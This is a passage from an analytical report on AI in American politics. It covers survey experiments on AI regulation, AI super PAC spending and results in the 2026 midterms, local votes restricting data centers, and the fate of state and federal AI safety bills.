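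The preference for safety held in all three areas, was similar on the left and right, and was stronger among people who considered AI risky or unpredictable. It was weakest in India and China, and the result in China could have been due to chance. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, and Chinese respondents preferred national ones. These views are discouraging for strategists who want a treaty, since the United States and China would have to lead it. However, international rules were more popular for AI in warfare than in the workplace, and Lundgren and Tallberg did not ask about extinction or loss of control.

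About 39 percent of participants failed an attention check that told them to select only "Radio" and "TikTok" from a list of news sources. Participants also chose the first proposal listed 55.8 percent of the time, so being listed first helped a proposal almost as much as aiming at safety did. Many of these choices were therefore not firm convictions. Neither problem explains the main result, though, because the researchers placed the features at random, and the preferences were slightly stronger among people who passed the check.

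The experiment measured support for different types of AI regulation, and even the less popular types scored above the midpoint when people rated them separately. None of the proposals included a price, and participants did not have to choose between regulating AI and lowering the cost of health care, so the experiment did not measure how high a priority AI regulation was for them.

### Candidates' positions on AI

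Toscano and Stone (2026) came closer to measuring votes in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that opposes preemption, in which the federal government blocks state AI laws. Each person read about one candidate for the 2026 midterms, with a randomly chosen party and position. The candidate favored making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state regulation of AI, or speeding up permits for power plants that serve data centers. Participants then said whether this made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

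Supporting liability for harm to children helped candidates of both parties. In the 17 states where Trump had done best, supporting preemption hurt Republican candidates among both Trump voters and Democrats. In the states where Trump had done worst, however, Republican voters preferred Republican candidates who supported preemption. Toscano and Stone concluded that there were "absolutely no pro-AI positions that are winners", which goes beyond their results.

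The finer comparisons also rest on small groups. Two parties, three positions, three kinds of state and two kinds of voter make 36 groups, with no more than about 170 people in each on average. A difference of ten points between two groups could therefore easily be chance.

The effects are net shares, meaning the percentage who became more likely to support the candidate minus the percentage who became less likely. A net share can greatly exaggerate the number of votes at stake. Suppose 40 of 100 people say they are more likely to vote for a candidate and 10 say they are less likely, for a net gain of 30. If 38 of the 40 were already going to vote for her, and all of the 10 still will, she gains only two votes. Toscano and Stone themselves advise taking people's reports about changing their votes "with a grain of salt".

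Participants learned the candidate's party and one position on AI, but nothing about prices, immigration or abortion. The experiment therefore measured how that position affected the way people said they would vote, but not how much AI mattered to them relative to other issues. A conjoint experiment could measure both by asking people to choose between two candidates who differed on all these subjects. Researchers could then directly compare the effects of AI policy and abortion policy on people's choices.

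*Who Can Assert Ownership Over Automation* (Borwein, Bonikowski and colleagues, 2024) compared three campaign promises in ten countries. Participants read excerpts from speeches in which a candidate promised to protect workers from offshoring, from automation and AI, or from changes in what consumers buy. The promise to protect workers from technology won less support than the other two. It did appeal to workers who felt vulnerable to technology, so a candidate might do better with them than with the public as a whole.

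Voters may also want stricter AI rules without turning against parties that misuse AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) tested how Americans reacted to learning that parties had used AI to deceive voters. Learning this increased support for strict regulation, including a ban on AI development, but did not significantly reduce the parties' popularity among supporters, opponents or independents.

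Most of these experiments gave people only one side's message. In an election, a candidate who supports AI regulation can expect an opponent to say that regulation will eliminate jobs or help China. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four small, informal surveys about arguments for AI risk, whose results its author found "very confusing". One reader noted that adding counterarguments had reversed the effect, and suggested following each counterargument with a reply. These surveys are too informal to show how a real debate would go, but they give some reason to doubt that a message would keep its full effect once an opponent answered it.

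### Tests by campaign firms

Campaign firms run far more experiments on what wins votes than universities do, but they choose which results to publish. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026) draws on tests of more than 1,000 political videos from January 2025 to March 2026. The firm reported that populist videos about AI increased support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did. Of the studies here, this one comes closest to comparing AI with other issues as a way to win votes.

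It is hard to tell what caused any effect on viewers from the example script that Blue Rose published. The script warns that AI will eliminate 75 percent of jobs within five years, then promises a guaranteed job, protected income of up to $250,000, free health care premiums and secure housing, all paid for by corporations and billionaires. Viewers may have liked the promise of free health care premiums and cared little about AI.

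*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), by the technology policy think tank ITIF, objects that the 75 percent figure has no credible basis and calls the presentation a campaign tool. Blue Rose may still have measured the effect correctly, since a false claim can change opinions. But the result is a poor guide to how well an honest advertisement would work, or how well this one would work if an opponent exposed the claim.

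Publishing only the best results creates another problem, because the highest score in a test usually reflects luck as well as persuasiveness. Blue Rose Research's *New Research on Gas Prices* (2026), for example, tested 21 messages on 5,474 people and highlighted the top performers. If 21 messages were equally persuasive and each estimate had a standard error, or typical chance error, of one percentage point, the highest-scoring message would appear, on average, about 1.9 points more persuasive than it was.

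This kind of luck affects an average over many AI videos less than it affects the result for the single best-performing video. But Blue Rose still decided which videos to test, how to sort them into topics and which comparison to publish. In the same presentation, it ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in importance, although AI had risen more than any other issue over the previous year. If both results are right, a video about AI can persuade some viewers even when few of them had considered AI important.

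## Candidates, campaign money and local votes on data centers

In 2026, American candidates and donors made AI a campaign issue on a large scale for the first time, after it had hardly come up two years earlier. Democrats and their allies ran only two ads that mentioned Big Tech between 2020 and 2024, according to *The AI Election* (2026) by Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies. Data centers were not yet a political liability either. Supporters at the time presented them as a way to spread Silicon Valley's wealth to the rest of the country, according to Rouhandeh's *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (2026).

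The 2024 development that mattered most for AI politics was Fairshake, a super PAC funded by cryptocurrency companies. It spent tens of millions of dollars to punish candidates who favored strict regulation and to reward friendly ones in both parties. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) and *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026) both describe AI donors as following this model. The strategy can work without changing many votes, because a legislator who has watched a colleague lose to such a campaign may avoid the subject.

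### The groups that spent money on AI

Virginia's 2025 race for governor was an early sign that campaigning on data centers could help a candidate. Abigail Spanberger won after connecting high utility bills with her argument that data centers should "pay their fair share" for electricity, according to GZERO Media.

That August, investors and OpenAI's president launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs with about $100 million. Two Democrats known for AI safety bills, Scott Wiener in California and Alex Bores in New York, later announced US House campaigns in the same week. *The AI midterms have already begun*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer, dated the start of the contest to their announcements, more than a year before election day. A rival network, Public First, followed within months, and two smaller groups took a more aggressive approach in the autumn of 2026.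 The table draws mainly on *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups and their records.

| Group | Main backers or leaders | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman | Light regulation and one national law that overrides state laws |
| Public First | Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei and Anthropic researchers | Binding safety rules for the most advanced AI |
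| Guardrails Alliance | AI industry employees and unions of teachers and professors | Make AI industry money harmful to the candidates who take it |
| Tomorrow Together | Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy | Make Democrats the party that stands up to the AI industry |

Leading the Future and Public First each ran one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. Both relied on people who profit from AI, so their contest was partly a dispute within the industry. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem* reported that Anthropic gave $20 million to a nonprofit linked to Public First while Bores was campaigning, and Gage puts Anthropic's gifts at $40 million in all. According to Sledge, Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections. The restriction may matter less than it appears to, since money given for other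 purposes can free up funds for elections.

### Alex Bores and New York's 12th district

Bores, a New York State Assembly member, had co-written the RAISE Act, a state bill to regulate AI. In June 2026 he ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Sledge gives a slightly lower total for the two networks, $21.3 million, which was 42 percent of their spending on primaries that year. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

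Bores had nearly twice as much AI money on his side as against him, and he lost to a candidate with a similar message, so his defeat doesn't show that industry money can defeat a supporter of AI regulation. It also doesn't show that voters were indifferent to AI. When the leading candidates take similar positions on an issue, it can do little to decide between them, however much voters care about it.

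Leading the Future could still have benefited if other politicians saw that sponsoring an AI bill might hurt them politically. Bores thought the attack had the opposite effect. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes The Intercept's reporting, quotes him as saying the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". As a defeated candidate, he had reason to look for some good in the result, but Sledge also suggests that the New York primary may have pushed the industry out of public view.

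Abdul El-Sayed made AI a prominent part of his campaign in Michigan's Democratic primary for the US Senate, which he won. His platform joined Senator Bernie Sanders's calls for regulation and public ownership and went further, according to The New Republic's *A Michigan Dem Just Dropped an AI Plan Even Tougher Than Bernie’s*. By election day he was calling AI the most important issue and proposing a ban on superintelligence and a cabinet-level agency to regulate AI, according to *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026). His nomination shows that a candidate could take a strong position on catastrophic AI risk and survive a competitive primary, but not how many people voted for him because of it, especially as he tied AI to jobs and the cost of living.

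### How much the groups spent

By November 6, AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million on the 2026 federal races, according to Gage. Stan, using a different tracker, reports $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Both totals cover the whole election cycle, and most of the money went to primaries. The committees' post-election reports, due on December 3, could change the figures.

Groups that favored regulation spent $44.4 million of Gage's total, while those that wanted fewer restrictions on the industry spent $27.9 million. This reverses the usual picture of a rich industry facing poorly funded critics, although Anthropic's staff supplied some of the larger sum. Elon Musk, whose companies include an AI developer, contributed more than $400 million to midterm campaigns, far more than either side spent. Candidates he backed could have lost for many reasons unrelated to AI, so counting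 his money would make the results harder to interpret.

Donors had given far more than the super PACs spent. Campaign Legal Center counted over $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and to groups that don't have to disclose their donors. Leading the Future in particular left much of its money unspent. By October 26 it had spent $7.4 million on general election races and had $34 million left, according to Bot Mutiny. In the end it spent about $10 million on those races, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million, according to Stan. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, found that the group had reported no new donations in the third quarter.

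Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Campaign finance observers told The Intercept that the groups had realized how far the public had turned against AI. Leading the Future may also have backed candidates who were sure to win because that is a fairly safe way to make friends in Congress, which would have been true even if AI had been popular.

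### Who won and who lost

Leading the Future backed Republicans in three competitive general elections, and all three lost. The most expensive race was for the Senate in South Carolina, where it supported Darline Graham. Stan puts the spending there at $4.8 million, while Gage found $3.2 million in official filings. Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. The other two losing candidates were Aaron Flint in Montana's 1st district and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina's 1st.

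Public First's results split by party. The four Democrats in Gage's account all won, including Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who had sponsored a comprehensive AI bill in Colorado. Four of the five Republicans lost, while Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won although one ad attacked him for supporting tax breaks for Meta.

Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together urged voters to reject candidates because of their records on AI or their support from the industry. Guardrails Alliance had five general election targets and Tomorrow Together had six, and all of them lost. Gage reports this as "11 for 11", but Senator Jon Husted of Ohio was on both lists, so the groups opposed ten people.

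| Candidates named by Gage | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans backed by Leading the Future in its three competitive races | 0 | 3 |
| Republicans backed by Public First | 1 | 4 |
| Republican Senate candidates backed by Alliance for a Better Future, a pro-industry group | 0 | 3 |
| Republicans targeted by Guardrails Alliance or Tomorrow Together | 0 | 9 |
| Democrats backed by Public First | 4 | 0 |
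| Democrat backed by Leading the Future in Florida's 25th district | 1 | 0 |
| Democrat targeted by Guardrails Alliance | 0 | 1 |

Flint and Buckhout appear in both the first and fourth rows, so the table includes 18 different Republicans, 17 of whom lost. The table leaves out the races that Leading the Future entered in safe seats, and the definition of a competitive seat is itself uncertain. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) counts South Carolina as the only competitive race that Leading the Future entered.

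### Testing for an effect of AI

Party explains these results much better than AI does. Of the 18 Republicans in the table, 17 lost, including some supported by the industry's allies, some supported by AI safety advocates, and some attacked by critics of the industry.

The two big networks backed opposing candidates in Florida's 25th district. Leading the Future supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who won, and Public First supported the Republican, Scott Singer. If voters had been punishing candidates for industry support, it should have shown in this race, though it is only one race. The result also contradicts Gage's statement that Leading the Future lost every competitive contest it entered, unless Moskowitz's seat was safe.

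All nine Republicans targeted by Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together lost, but so did eight of the nine other Republicans in the table who had AI money behind them and were on neither target list. This makes the groups' record less remarkable. If the targets had faced the same odds, there would have been about a 35 percent chance that all nine would have lost without the groups' involvement. The comparison is rough because the seats were not alike and AI groups had spent money in all of them. The targets were also probably weaker than average, since campaign groups like to attack candidates who can be beaten. Guardrails Alliance began its push in competitive districts less than four weeks before the election (Curi 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*).

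Races with little or no AI spending are a better comparison. Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans, and at most 14 of those seats appear in Gage's account of the competitive contests. More than two dozen seats therefore changed hands in other races. Some of those races may have had smaller amounts of AI money, but the groups did not make them a priority.

The swing also reached state legislatures, which were far from the AI groups' federal campaigns. In *Voters favored limiting data center development*, Bonatesta (2026) of Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections, reports that by November 5 Democrats had gained a net 262 state legislative seats and Republicans had not increased their numbers in any chamber. In 2018, when Trump was also president but AI was not a campaign issue, Democrats gained 308 state legislative seats and 41 House seats. An unpopular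 president's party can evidently lose this badly even when AI is not an issue.

AI could still have added a point or two to the Democrats' margin in some places. To test this, researchers would compare the swing toward the Democrats in seats that had AI advertising with the swing in similar seats that had none. If they had ten seats with AI ads and 30 without, and districts typically differed from the average swing by five points, they could not reliably detect an effect smaller than about 3.6 points. Most advertising campaigns probably move a race by less than that, so an effect large enough to decide a close seat could go undetected.

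Graham's loss does not show that the industry's support hurt her, although that support gave Andrews something to attack. Rouhandeh describes the spending on Graham as an industry's attempt to keep its allies in a hostile climate. If donors give to candidates who are already in trouble, spending will be correlated with defeat even when it helps.

Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California whom Guardrails Alliance opposed, is the case that a Democratic wave explains least well. He lost in a year when his party gained seats almost everywhere. California allows two candidates of the same party to meet in November, so the national swing may not have helped him. An incumbent can lose for many local reasons, and one defeat is weak evidence about AI's effect on voters, but a group trying to show that it could frighten Democrats as well as Republicans would naturally cite this one.

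### Ads that avoided AI

The AI groups Leading the Future and Public First spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races, but their television and digital ads largely avoided the subject of AI, according to Curi. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, written for the investigative group Bellingcat, Koltai (2026) analyzed more than 300 of the online video campaigns. One ad in Utah praised the Democrat Ben McAdams because he "fought back against MAGA", while another in Texas promoted the Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior".

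If such an ad changed votes, the groups' spending affected the election, but a voter who chose McAdams because he opposed Trump was not expressing a view about AI. The groups had the money to find out which messages worked, so their choice of subject suggests they thought ads about Trump would be more persuasive than ads about AI in the races they most wanted to win. Leading the Future had another reason to avoid talking about AI, because most voters disagreed with its position.

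Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together did try to make AI the subject. A sister organization, Guardrails Action, warned politicians of "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety rules (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). The two groups' ads come closer to testing whether AI can win votes, but they ran in some of the same seats as many other Democratic attacks.

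Candidates talked about technology more than the two big networks did. Tech Oversight found that Democrats and their allies spent an estimated $60 million on messages about AI or holding technology companies to account in 136 federal and gubernatorial races. It argues that over a hundred campaigns would not have chosen the subject unless it worked, because campaigns test their messages before spending this much.

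The increase since 2024 is too large to dismiss, although Tech Oversight compares two ads in the earlier period with 136 races in the later one. The argument about message testing is reasonable, but Tech Oversight wants Democrats to keep attacking the industry, and its category is very broad. It includes ads that tie a governor to Musk and a congressman to Jeff Bezos. Most of the messages connected technology companies or data centers to the cost of living or corruption in Washington, issues the campaigns already wanted to raise. Fewer warned about AI's dangers, called for a pause on data centers or accused insurers of using AI to deny care.

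### Forty of 41 local votes

The results were much clearer when people voted on data centers directly. Ten states held 41 local contests about data centers on November 3, the largest number on record, according to *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026), a survey by a lobbying firm. By Bonatesta's count, the side that wanted to limit data centers won 40 of them.

| What was on the ballot | Contests | Result |
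|---|---|---|
| Full ban on data centers | 5 | All passed |
| Partial ban, such as a ban on large centers only | 12 | All passed |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | All passed |
| Zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | All passed |
| Nonbinding statement against data centers | 2 | Both passed |
| Nonbinding statement in favor of data centers | 7 | All failed |
| Rezoning or another step to allow a project | 6 | All failed |
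| Review requirement for data centers and other developments | 1 | Failed |

The only exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected the review requirement. Voters elsewhere had backed limits in all six similar measures decided earlier in 2026. Three more votes were due in December, two in Clarksville, Arkansas, and one in Mandan, North Dakota.

Twenty of the 41 measures resolved to halt, pause or ban data centers, although Merchant (2026) wrote in *A generative election* that all but one did. Nine of the 41 contests were nonbinding, and 21 were in Ohio, including four in the city of Wilmington. People in one city who dislike a project will probably vote against it all four times, so the contests are not all independent evidence.

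The places that voted were not typical either, because a ballot measure usually follows a dispute, and a town that welcomes its data center has little reason to hold a vote. But a habit of voting yes or no cannot explain the result, since people approved 27 measures against data centers and rejected 13 in favor. The result also matches national opinion. Rouhandeh reports that seven in ten Americans opposed having a data center built in their community, and the CBS News exit poll found that big majorities in every Senate battleground did too.

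The Democratic wave explains the defeat of Republican candidates, but it does not explain these votes in the same way, because local measures have no party label. According to Mills, Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford University, told the Newsweek webinar that Democrats and Republicans differed little in their votes in places that restricted data centers. The measures passed in Kansas and Florida as well as in California and Illinois. The exit poll suggests that many Republicans voted against a data center and for a Republican congressman on the same day.

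The local votes are therefore the best evidence that opposition to data centers could decide an outcome in 2026. Voting for a ban was a stronger commitment than answering a poll, because the town might lose tax revenue and construction jobs. But voters did not have to put data centers ahead of prices or health care, or choose between their preferred party and their preferred land-use rule, as they do when they elect a member of Congress. Montminy also describes recall elections that grew out of local data center disputes. These recalls come closer than the ballot measures to making data centers a test of who should hold office, because officials could lose their jobs over the issue.

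### Bills, water and land, or AI itself

The measures' wording mostly concerned buildings. Voters in Grove City, Ohio, gave themselves the right to approve or reject any project that covers over 50 acres, draws over 20 megawatts of power or needs over half a million gallons of water a day, according to Bonatesta. Voters in Perry, Ohio, required developers of very large data centers to provide financial guarantees in return for certain tax incentives. Adams County, Ohio, adopted zoning rules. None of these measures distinguished data centers that train dangerous AI models from those used for other purposes.

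This does not settle what voters were thinking. Local governments have power over land and zoning but little over AI models, so residents who feared AI would have had to express that fear through a zoning measure. Mills reports that Persily took concerns about electricity, water and the environment seriously but believed broader anxiety about AI also affected how people saw data centers. In Brent Buchanan's focus groups, explaining that data centers support GPS navigation and Netflix did little good. Participants said those services already worked and asked, "Why do we need more data centers?"

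The question of what a data center is for is partly about AI. People often accept noise and higher demand for electricity from a factory or hospital whose purpose they understand. They find the same problems harder to accept from a data center if they see no use for what it produces. Someone who has no fear of AI could react the same way simply because they consider the building useless.

Researchers could separate the two motives by asking some residents about a data center and others about a factory with the same size, electricity use and number of jobs. If opposition were equally strong, AI would have little to do with it. If people objected much more to the data center, distrust of AI or of technology companies would be a likely reason. The November ballots did not include such a comparison. The measures in Harwood and Grove City both covered other developments as well as data centers,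 and Harwood's failed while Grove City's passed.

People probably opposed data centers mainly because of utility bills, water and land, since these issues appear in the measures, in Spanberger's campaign and in most of the advertising. Distrust of AI seems to have made the opposition broader and harder to answer. Nothing in these votes suggests that fear of human extinction was important.

A town that bans data centers to protect its water has the same effect on the AI industry as one that bans them for fear of superintelligence. Hashim reported that Goldman Sachs warned investors after the election that short-term moratoria could affect about 45 percent of the planned expansion of US data center capacity. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) report in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that technology stocks fell on fears of a slower buildout. If moratoria spread that far, local residents could unintentionally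 slow AI development more than the safety movement's petitions had, though companies might instead build in towns that allow data centers or in other countries.

### Whether 2026 was an AI election

Reporters disagreed about how much AI affected the result. Hashim concluded in Transformer that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes except in certain local races and ballot measures. Chow (2026) wrote in Time's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centers had helped shape key races and helped Democrats win. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* also attributed the result partly to Democrats' use of anxiety about AI and technology.

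Hashim's verdict fits the results better. Democrats won in places with and without AI money, and neither Cygnal's 1 percent nor the exit poll's 56 percent shows that anyone changed sides because of AI. Time's claim is modest enough to hold even if AI helped in only a few races, most plausibly in South Carolina. But Democrats also won in Kansas and Texas, which people had considered just as unwinnable, so Andrews's victory does not need a special explanation.

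Irwin and colleagues took a position between the two. They thought that people had not voted solely because of AI, but that AI touched on issues that did decide votes, such as the economy, corruption and a sense that government served the wealthy. This view is consistent with the content of the campaign ads, but it is very hard to test because almost any new subject can be linked to the economy. They also observed that many different types of Democrats won, which is slight evidence against a large role for any one message, including El-Sayed's in Michigan.

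Politicians had their own reasons to favor one interpretation of the election. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who had co-sponsored an AI bill, argued in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that voters had backed guardrails for AI. Surveys show that voters wanted guardrails, but the election is weaker evidence that they had voted for them. Even a partly imaginary mandate can matter, since newly elected members act on what they believe won them their seats. Leading the Future drew the opposite conclusion and promised to return in 2028.

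Candidates may also have removed the issue from some races by changing their positions before the vote. According to Mills, Andrew Mamo, the Democratic communications adviser, noted that the Republican governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, Josh Shapiro, both became more skeptical of data centers as the election approached. Abbott lost and Shapiro won. If both men moved because they feared their voters, AI affected what they did in office or promised to do, but the election results would not reflect it. Mamo had not seen either campaign's private polls and inferred the motive from the timing.

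## What lawmakers did with public support for regulation

From 2023 to 2026, most Americans wanted more rules on AI, but Congress passed no law on catastrophic AI risk. President Biden issued an executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked on his first day back in office. California, New York and Illinois passed laws on the most powerful models, though California and New York did so only after dropping some of the strictest requirements. The White House wanted Congress to stop states from making such laws, but Congress twice declined.

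### An executive order that lasted 15 months

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest new AI models to tell the government how they had tested them for safety. Two days later, the United Kingdom opened the first AI Safety Summit, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

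Both measures moved in the direction the public favored, but most US voters wanted to slow AI down, and neither the order nor the declaration slowed anyone. Little evidence suggests that polls caused them. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of AI laws, OpenAI was openly calling for the government to license powerful models in 2023, so officials could act without fighting the leading company. A Hollywood film also seems to have worried the president, though Yudkowsky had suggested that one might set off a panic among the public. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI and found plenty more to worry about.

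The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, on the grounds that it hindered innovation, and Trump did so on January 20, 2025. Most Americans already thought the government had not gone far enough in regulating AI, so the repeal went against majority opinion, but it did Trump no obvious political harm. He had announced it before the election and won, as one would expect if hardly anyone was choosing a president based on AI policy.

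Part of Biden's policy survived. Trump's officials kept open the AI Safety Institute that Biden's administration had created, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In 2026 the center signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their release. A short period of official alarm produced a lasting agency, as the War on Poverty did in the 1960s.

### SB 1047 and its rival polls

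Polls were more prominent in the fight over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. State senator Scott Wiener, who won a US House seat two years later, sponsored it. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down completely. The state could have sued a developer whose model caused a catastrophe. CSIS notes that the bill also placed duties on auditors and on companies that supply computing power.

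Both sides published polls on the bill that summer. The AI Policy Institute polled Californians three times and found that between 59 and 70 percent supported it. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28 percent support.

| Sponsor of the 2024 poll | What the question told people | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, late August | The bill would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken precautions | 70% | 13% |
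| California Chamber of Commerce | The bill would create a state agency to decide how companies develop AI, and startups could face fines of tens of millions of dollars | 28% | 46% |

The two organizations' figures could both be genuine despite the 42-point gap in support, because most people had probably never heard of SB 1047 and judged the description in front of them. The Chamber's description was less accurate, since few small startups spend $100 million on training a model. The Chamber also told people that some thought the bill would drive companies and jobs out of California. The AI Policy Institute described the main provisions fairly but gave no reason to oppose them.

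Together, the polls suggest that Californians liked the idea of safety tests but had no firm opinion on this law. A politician can easily override such support. A governor could cite one poll if he signed the bill and the other if he vetoed it, and few voters would notice either way.

California's legislature passed SB 1047 by 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate. Musk, Hinton and Bengio supported it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, without mentioning the polls in his veto message. He objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, whether or not anyone used them for something risky, and could give people a false sense of security.

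The objection had some merit, because a small model can be dangerous, but it was as much a reason to cover more models as to cover none. The companies' lobbying may have influenced the governor more than he acknowledged in his veto message, though it had not stopped 78 legislators from voting for the bill.

### What sponsors removed from later bills

After the veto, Newsom commissioned experts to write a report on AI policy. The report, published in June 2025, emphasized transparency and proposed testing by independent evaluators. That September, he signed SB 53, a less strict bill by Wiener. In December, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, which Alex Bores had co-written. Both laws require developers of the most powerful models to publish plans for preventing a catastrophe. Illinois approved SB 315 in 2026.

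| Requirement | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, 2025 | RAISE Act, 2025 | Illinois SB 315, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outside audits | Yes | Optional | Optional | Yes |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No | No | No |

CSIS concludes that the most demanding proposals failed, while modest ones that resembled what companies already did became law. For example, the first version of New York's RAISE Act required outside audits, but the requirement met fierce opposition and is missing from the version Governor Hochul signed. California legislators added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. Both laws instead require developers to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator.

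Lawmakers dropped the shutdown requirement entirely, although it may be the most popular idea in AI policy. In the AI Policy Institute's 2026 survey, 86 percent of voters wanted an off switch for the most powerful systems. That survey came after these bills, but there is no reason to think an off switch was unpopular in 2025. Legislators passed a law on AI safety, as the public broadly wanted, but let companies influence the details that voters weren't following. There was also a technical reason to drop the requirement, since a developer can't shut down copies of a model that other people have already downloaded.

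Illinois is an exception to this pattern. Its law requires annual independent audits, which the California and New York laws do not. It passed when AI was a more salient issue than in 2025, and after Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026 because the model could find software vulnerabilities on its own. Either of these could have made legislators bolder.

### The 99–1 vote and the later push for preemption

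Opponents of regulation had less success when they tried to change the law themselves. In May 2025, House Republicans passed the One Big Beautiful Bill, a budget bill that included a 10-year ban on state AI laws. According to Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge as a Key Issue Concerning Voters*, more than 70 percent of likely voters in a survey that month wanted state and federal regulators to be involved in AI policy. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

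Public opinion did not change between the House vote for the ban and the Senate vote against it, so opinion alone cannot explain the different results. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the budget bill in the House, later said she had not known it contained the ban. By the time the Senate voted, state officials of both parties, child-safety groups and musicians had all objected. Attention from organized groups and the press seems to have made it harder for lawmakers to ignore a majority that had been quiet.

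Fewer senators opposed preemption than the margin suggests. Ted Cruz of Texas, who had championed the ban, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed and he was certain to lose. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose withdrawal ended that compromise, said she was worried about children, artists and conservatives. Concern about catastrophic risk had little to do with the result, although the vote preserved the laws that address it.

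The White House kept trying to limit state AI laws. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that agencies limit AI funding to states with burdensome rules. Late that year, Republicans tried to add a block on state AI laws to the annual defense bill, then dropped it. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that some Republicans had wanted to exempt state laws that shield children or prevent fraud. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A Navigator Research poll that month found that support for more AI regulation exceeded opposition by 48 percentage points.

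The December order, like the repeal of Biden's order, went against public opinion, but it could not cancel a state law by itself, and California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Trahan, the Democratic congresswoman who claimed a mandate for AI rules, points out that many of the world's top AI companies are still in California. She thinks this disproves the claim that regulation would hand the lead to China. It is weak evidence, because the law is light and has been in effect for less than a year, and a heavier law could have different effects.

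A powerful model changed officials' minds faster than any poll did. After Anthropic restricted its Mythos model, the White House considered requiring developers to submit their most capable models for review before release. Kevin Hassett, one of Trump's economic advisers, described this as making sure models had "been proven safe". The order that followed in June made the review voluntary.

Another voluntary measure came on September 29, when AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It relied on companies to run their own safeguards, with external audits and oversight by their boards. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had started the discussions and circulated draft language, according to Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".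 The administration evidently wanted to be seen responding to that month's alarm, but it left the decisions with the companies.

### The FRONTIER Act

Some members of Congress wanted binding rules. On June 4, 2026, Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It covered catastrophic risk along with cybersecurity, research and the workforce, and it would have stopped states for three years from regulating the development of AI models.

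Groups representing industry, civil society and labor all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group that thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a split between Democrats who would compromise with Republicans and those who wanted much stronger regulation. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, advised Congress not to pass the draft as written, but said a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

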